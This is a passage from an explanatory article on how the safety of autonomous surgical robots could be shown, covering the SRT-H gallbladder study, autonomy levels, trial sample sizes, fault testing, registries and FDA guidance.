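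"Error" is also more useful if it covers only cases where people could reasonably have known better and acted differently at the time. Waymo's engineers failed to predict how the August update would affect the feature for avoiding buses. Whether that was an error in this sense depends on how thoroughly they tested the update around school buses. The decision to keep operating during school hours is easier to examine, because the managers who made it knew that the cars had passed stopped buses.

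Keeping the cars on the road was not necessarily the wrong decision. In Austin, Waymo's cars have had about 2.7 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. If people had driven 100,000 of those miles instead, the expected result would have been about a quarter of an additional injury crash. The managers had to weigh that against the chance of hitting a child near a bus, which was probably small but hard to estimate from a few weeks of incidents. They could also have avoided most of the trade-off, for example by using safety drivers or keeping the cars off streets with bus stops for an hour or two a day.

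## How could anyone show that a robot operating alone is safer than a surgeon?

The safety evidence for Waymo's cars comes from 271 million driverless miles and a good estimate of how often people crash on the same roads. Surgical robots that work alone have no comparable record. The best-known experiment covered eight gallbladders, all outside the body. But "working alone" can mean several things, and some robots already carry out parts of operations on patients while a surgeon only watches.

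### Levels of autonomy

In *Medical robotics* (2017), Yang, Patel and colleagues proposed six levels of autonomy for medical robots, starting at level 0 (no autonomy), because carmakers had such a scale and medicine did not. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (2024), Lee, Baker and colleagues used a similar scale, from 1 to 5, to classify 49 surgical robots that the FDA cleared between 2015 and 2023.

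| Level | What the robot does | Cleared robots | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves only under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 | da Vinci |
| 2 | Carries out a preset action for one task | 4 | A water jet that removes prostate tissue |
| 3 | Makes a plan for the individual patient and carries it out under supervision | 3 | A robot that mills bone for a new hip or knee |
| 4 | Carries out a whole procedure with little human involvement | 0 | None |
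| 5 | Operates with no human involved | 0 | None |

The labels are less exact than they look. *Surgery 4.0*, a more recent review, puts bone milling at level 4, along with laser eye surgery and focused radiation to the brain. In all three, the clinician approves a plan and supervises while the machine carries it out.

*Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* describes an international technical report that avoids this dispute by separating four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring. With a bone-milling robot, the software generates the plan, the surgeon selects it, the robot executes it and the surgeon monitors. This breakdown is more useful to a hospital than a single number because it shows where to look for errors. For instance, the surgeon might approve a bad plan or notice a bad cut too late.

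A high level of autonomy does not necessarily mean a high risk. One of the three robots at level 3 harvests hair follicles. Some autonomous devices, such as pumps that adjust a diabetic's insulin, also treat patients without anyone watching. They measure one or two things and can take only a few actions, whereas a robot cutting soft tissue has to interpret a picture that changes with every cut.

### Eight pig gallbladders

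A team led from Johns Hopkins University reported in *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) that a robot had carried out part of a gallbladder removal without a surgeon steering it. The team fitted its AI system to a da Vinci robot and tested it on eight pig gallbladders that it had not encountered in training, and it succeeded on all of them.

The system learned by imitating people, who operated the robot on 34 other pig gallbladders while the researchers recorded about 17 hours of camera images and arm movements. According to the project's web page, *SRT-H* (2025), this produced roughly 18,000 short demonstrations. In some of them, the operator deliberately put the robot in a bad position, such as a missed grasp, and then showed how to recover. Without these, the system would have had no example to follow after a mistake.

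SRT-H consists of two AI models. Every three seconds, the high-level model takes in the five latest images and produces a plain-language instruction for the next step, such as placing the second clip on the left tube. It also decides whether the robot needs a correction and, if so, which one, for example "move right arm to the right". The low-level model turns either the step or the correction into about two seconds of movement. A person can also correct the robot in ordinary language.

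The test covered 17 steps. The robot had to grab the gallbladder, find the duct and the artery that connect it to the body, clip both and cut them with scissors. The test did not include freeing the gallbladder from the liver. People reloaded the clips and changed the tools, as a nurse would. In videos on the project's page, the robot moves the clip applier toward both tubes at once, overshoots its target with it, or misses the gallbladder with the grasping tool. The high-level model corrects each mistake.

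These corrections were essential. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that the high-level model chose the right next step 97% of the time. If the robot had had only one chance at each of the 17 steps, it would have completed only about 60% of operations (0.97^17 ≈ 0.596). The model correctly judged whether a correction was needed 95% of the time, but chose the right correction only 70% of the time. A wrong correction is usually harmless if the robot can try again three seconds later, but trying again doesn't help if it has already cut the wrong tube.

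In a preliminary comparison, the robot moved less, and more smoothly, than an expert surgeon but took about 41% longer. The researchers had altered the instruments so that they didn't clip or cut, which let the robot and the surgeon work on the same tissue. Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig* reports that the system also worked from changed starting positions, and the researchers tried it with red dye in place of blood. But the dye didn't reproduce continued bleeding from a torn artery, and the organs were on a bench, so they didn't move with a patient's breathing.

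### Experiments on living animals

Robots had done some surgery autonomously before SRT-H. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026) dates the field to 1991, when a robot called PROBOT removed prostate tissue, and reports that only three earlier studies had removed a complete tumour autonomously. The first of those used rubber tumours in silicone. Another robot, STAR, has joined tissue in living animals, but it relied on markers and planning software that engineers had written for that task.

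A learned system has now operated on living animals too. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary keyhole instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations of appendix removal on four live rabbits. A robot trained on these recordings then completed the operation in three of four other rabbits.

A surgeon supervised throughout and had to tell the robot which phase of the operation it was in, because the software meant to identify the phase from video failed with the endoscope used in the live operations. Yee and colleagues therefore do not claim full autonomy. The failure is informative because hospitals replace their cameras from time to time, and a new camera would not make a surgeon lose track of the operation.

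Autonomous camera control is further along. In *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*, a robot controlled the view throughout complete operations in living subjects. The picture was better and the workload lower than when a person assisted. A badly aimed camera can delay the surgeon or hide bleeding, but it doesn't cut tissue.

In July 2026, news reports announced that humanoid robots had performed surgery on live pigs for the first time. Surgeons were steering the robots, so the operations were not autonomous (Cockerill, *World First*, 2026). At the University of California San Diego, a humanoid robot and a surgeon removed one gallbladder, and two humanoid robots removed another (ABC News, *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time*, 2026). *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) reports 56 minutes of console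 time in the first case and 32 in the second. The team deployed the robots eight times in the first operation and four in the second, and the longest pauses were for recalibration or repositioning. A robot that can stand in a human assistant's place could be useful, but two steered operations don't show how well it would decide what to cut.

The review *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* reports no clinical investigations of autonomous surgical AI in human patients. The machines that already mill bone or reshape corneas follow a plan that a clinician has approved.

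### How many operations would be enough?

Eight successes out of eight is a good result for a research project and very weak evidence of safety. If the true chance of failure is *p*, the chance of *n* operations without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate still compatible with the result, at the usual 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

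Eight operations without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%. A robot that failed once in every 12 operations would have about an even chance of completing eight without a failure. By the same standard, the one failure in four rabbits is compatible with a failure rate of up to 75%.

For larger numbers, the formula comes to about 3/*n*. Showing that a harm occurs in fewer than 0.3% of operations therefore takes about 1,000 operations without a case. Most good robots would fail even this test. Severe bile duct injuries occur in about 0.2% of laparoscopic gallbladder removals, and a robot with that rate would have only a 14% chance of completing 1,000 operations without one. If one injury occurred, the robot would need about 1,580 operations in total to meet the same standard.

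A comparison with surgeons takes far more patients, because chance affects both groups. If the two rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number needed in each group is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 sets the usual limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). The difference between the rates is squared, so trials must be very large to detect differences in rare harms.

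| What the trial has to show | Patients in each group |
|---|---|
| Complications fall from 23.1% to 16.2%, as in the REAL trial | 520 |
| Bile duct injuries double, from 0.2% to 0.4% | 11,700 |
| Bile duct injuries halve, from 0.2% to 0.1% | 23,500 |
| Bile duct injuries rise by less than 0.1 percentage points, if the true rate is 0.2% in both groups | 31,300 |

REAL, the rectal cancer trial, enrolled 1,240 patients in about four years. That was enough to detect a difference in ordinary complications, but detecting a doubling of bile duct injuries would take about 19 times as many patients. A trial that size could therefore correctly show that an autonomous robot had fewer complications than surgeons, yet have almost no chance of detecting that it caused twice as many of the most serious ones.

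It may be fair to ask a robot to complete 1,000 operations without an injury, even though nobody asks this of a newly qualified surgeon. A new surgeon has been trained and supervised in much the same way as thousands of others whose results are known, and a poor one harms only their own patients, whereas all copies of a robot would have the same weakness. The copies would also collect evidence faster, since 100 robots performing twelve operations a month each would reach 1,000 in less than a month, while a surgeon who performs 200 a year needs five years.

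A fair trial would also compare the robot with the care its patients would otherwise have received. Experts at a busy hospital would set a higher standard than most patients can count on, and a robot slightly worse than those experts could still help patients who would otherwise wait months for an operation.

### Evidence that doesn't need thousands of patients

Counting injuries is slow because they are rare, but engineers can deliberately create the conditions that lead to them. Before a robot operates on anyone, engineers can test it hundreds of times on the situations it is most likely to get wrong.

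Testing would best start with difficult cases, because a run of ordinary operations includes few of them. Suppose one patient in ten has a badly inflamed gallbladder. If a robot completed 300 operations on a typical mix of patients without a failure, only about 30 would have involved an inflamed gallbladder, and its failure rate in such patients could still be nearly 10%. If all 300 patients had inflamed gallbladders, the rate could be no more than about 1%. Before a trial in patients, researchers would have to test the robot on animals, donated bodies or realistic models, with different cameras, lighting and amounts of blood.

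Simulators can add many more cases, if the test measures the right thing. Yee and colleagues compared 31 versions of their software by having each one operate 16 times in a simulator. They also measured how closely each version's movements matched the surgeon's in recordings, which is the quicker and more common test. The versions that matched best tended to be less safe in the simulator, where they had to act on the results of their own movements. Yee and colleagues used the simulator only to choose between versions, because simulated soft tissue is not reliable enough to predict what happens in a real body.

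Engineers can look for silent failures by causing faults deliberately. They could cover a camera, shift the registration by 3 mm, or make a stapler report a complete line of staples when it had fired only half of them. Suppose a camera fault occurs in one operation in 1,000 and the robot fails to detect it 5% of the time. An undetected fault would then occur once in 20,000 operations, and engineers would need about 60,000 ordinary operations without one to show that it was no more common than that. But if they caused the fault 59 times and the robot detected it every time, they could be 95% confident that it misses the fault less than 5% of the time. Like Cruise's simulations, this method covers only the faults that engineers have thought of.

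A surgeon's ability to take over from the robot needs separate testing. In the presentation *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices*, FDA official Agler (2026) warns that a machine may carry out an error before anyone can stop it, and that people who do less may lose track of the patient's condition. The instruments in the rabbit experiment could move at up to 50 mm a second. If a supervisor took half a second to react, an instrument at full speed would travel 25 mm, far enough to cut through a bile duct. A realistic drill would therefore surprise a surgeon after an hour of watching uneventful operations, and would measure both how quickly the surgeon responded and what happened to the simulated patient.

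The team should also decide in advance when to take over. The humanoid study set such criteria, including an unstable animal, a poor view and a technical problem that made it unsafe to continue. In a trial, patients whose surgeon took over should still count in the robot's results. Leaving them out would improve the robot's figures by removing operations that were going badly.

### After the first patients

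Even a robot that passed all these tests would have unknown faults, so its maker should release it in stages, with a rule for stopping. Suppose the first stage covers 1,000 gallbladder removals and ends early if there are five bile duct injuries. If the robot's true injury rate is 0.2%, the same as that of laparoscopic surgeons, the chance of stopping it by mistake is about 5%. If the rate is 1%, the chance of stopping it is 97%. But if the rate is 0.4%, twice that of surgeons, the chance is only 37%, so the robot would probably go on to more hospitals, and later stages would have to detect the higher injury rate.

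Device logs can provide warnings before anyone is hurt. A robot like SRT-H could record every correction, and if it began aiming at the wrong tube more often, the logs would show this long before injuries rose. Researchers would still have to check that these near misses predict real harm, because early measures can mislead. In the cervical cancer trial, the short-term results favoured the method that led to more deaths.

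Logs also have to include the periods when something goes wrong. In *Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms* (2026), a veterinarian steered a robot through part of a gallbladder removal on a live pig. The robot stopped reporting its position for 3.7 minutes and needed a software restart. The researchers reasonably left this period out of their analysis of the operator's movements, but in a safety study it would be the most important part of the operation. The same paper used public recordings of 99 gallbladder removals with another company's robot, Versius, so manufacturers can evidently share this kind of data.

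Finally, a registry could collect data on more patients than a trial can. Unlike MAUDE, it would record every operation, including the uneventful ones, along with the software version, the difficulty of the case, any takeover and the patient's health years later. American surgeons remove about 700,000 gallbladders a year, so the 23,400 patients needed to detect a doubling of bile duct injuries are about 3% of one year's operations. Hospitals could also run a trial within the registry by randomly assigning patients to the robot or a surgeon and following them through existing records. The registry would have to keep running because a shared fault can appear after years of good results.

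### What the FDA asks for

The FDA's draft guidance from September 2026 covers robotically assisted devices, the kind a surgeon controls. According to Kelly, its subjects include system delays, control of the instruments' movement and position, the surgeon's view, software, wireless technology, cybersecurity, clinical data, labelling and training. These would cover many of the faults that have stopped or misdirected da Vinci robots. Kelly does not mention staged release or registries, which is unsurprising because the guidance is about what to submit before a product goes on sale.

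Some industry and patient groups have asked the FDA to limit the cybersecurity requirements in its draft guidance on robotic surgery devices, bring the draft into line with its other guidance, and answer questions about animal testing and simulation, according to *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*, from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. Consistent rules would save work without making anyone less safe. A clear policy on simulation would be especially valuable for makers of autonomous robots, who will want to rely heavily on simulation. Weaker cybersecurity requirements are harder to justify, since an attacker who could alter one update might affect every robot that received it.

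The FDA dealt with autonomy separately, at a workshop on 2 and 3 December. The FDA's *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026) says the workshop was meant to gather views from manufacturers, clinicians, patients and the public on how to judge robotic devices that work autonomously or are operated remotely. It was a discussion and set no requirements. RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise* reports that the agency has now authorised more than 50 robotic systems. Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that guidance on surgical robots is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

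Agler's suggestions are the best indication of what evidence the agency might want for an autonomous robot. They include bench tests, animal and clinical studies, validation of the algorithm, and tests of how people use the device. Most of the evidence needed before a robot operates on its first patients would fit into one of these categories, but they don't specify how many difficult cases or induced faults would be enough.

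Much depends on which route to market the FDA requires. Manufacturers brought 44 of the 49 robots in Lee and colleagues' review to market through the 510(k) route, by showing that each was similar enough to an existing product. Only 19 of the 49 had clinical test data, although these included all three at level 3. Through the 510(k) route, a company could add a little autonomy to each new model and never have to show that the final one was as safe as a surgeon. Agler warns manufacturers that adding autonomy may move a device into the highest risk class, which normally requires direct evidence of safety and effectiveness. Lee and colleagues point out that getting approval in that class is slow and expensive and could keep smaller companies out. Those drawbacks seem justified for a robot that cuts without a surgeon's hand on the controls. But no affordable trial before approval could rule out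 a doubling of the rarest injuries, so the FDA would also have to make the registry a condition of sale.
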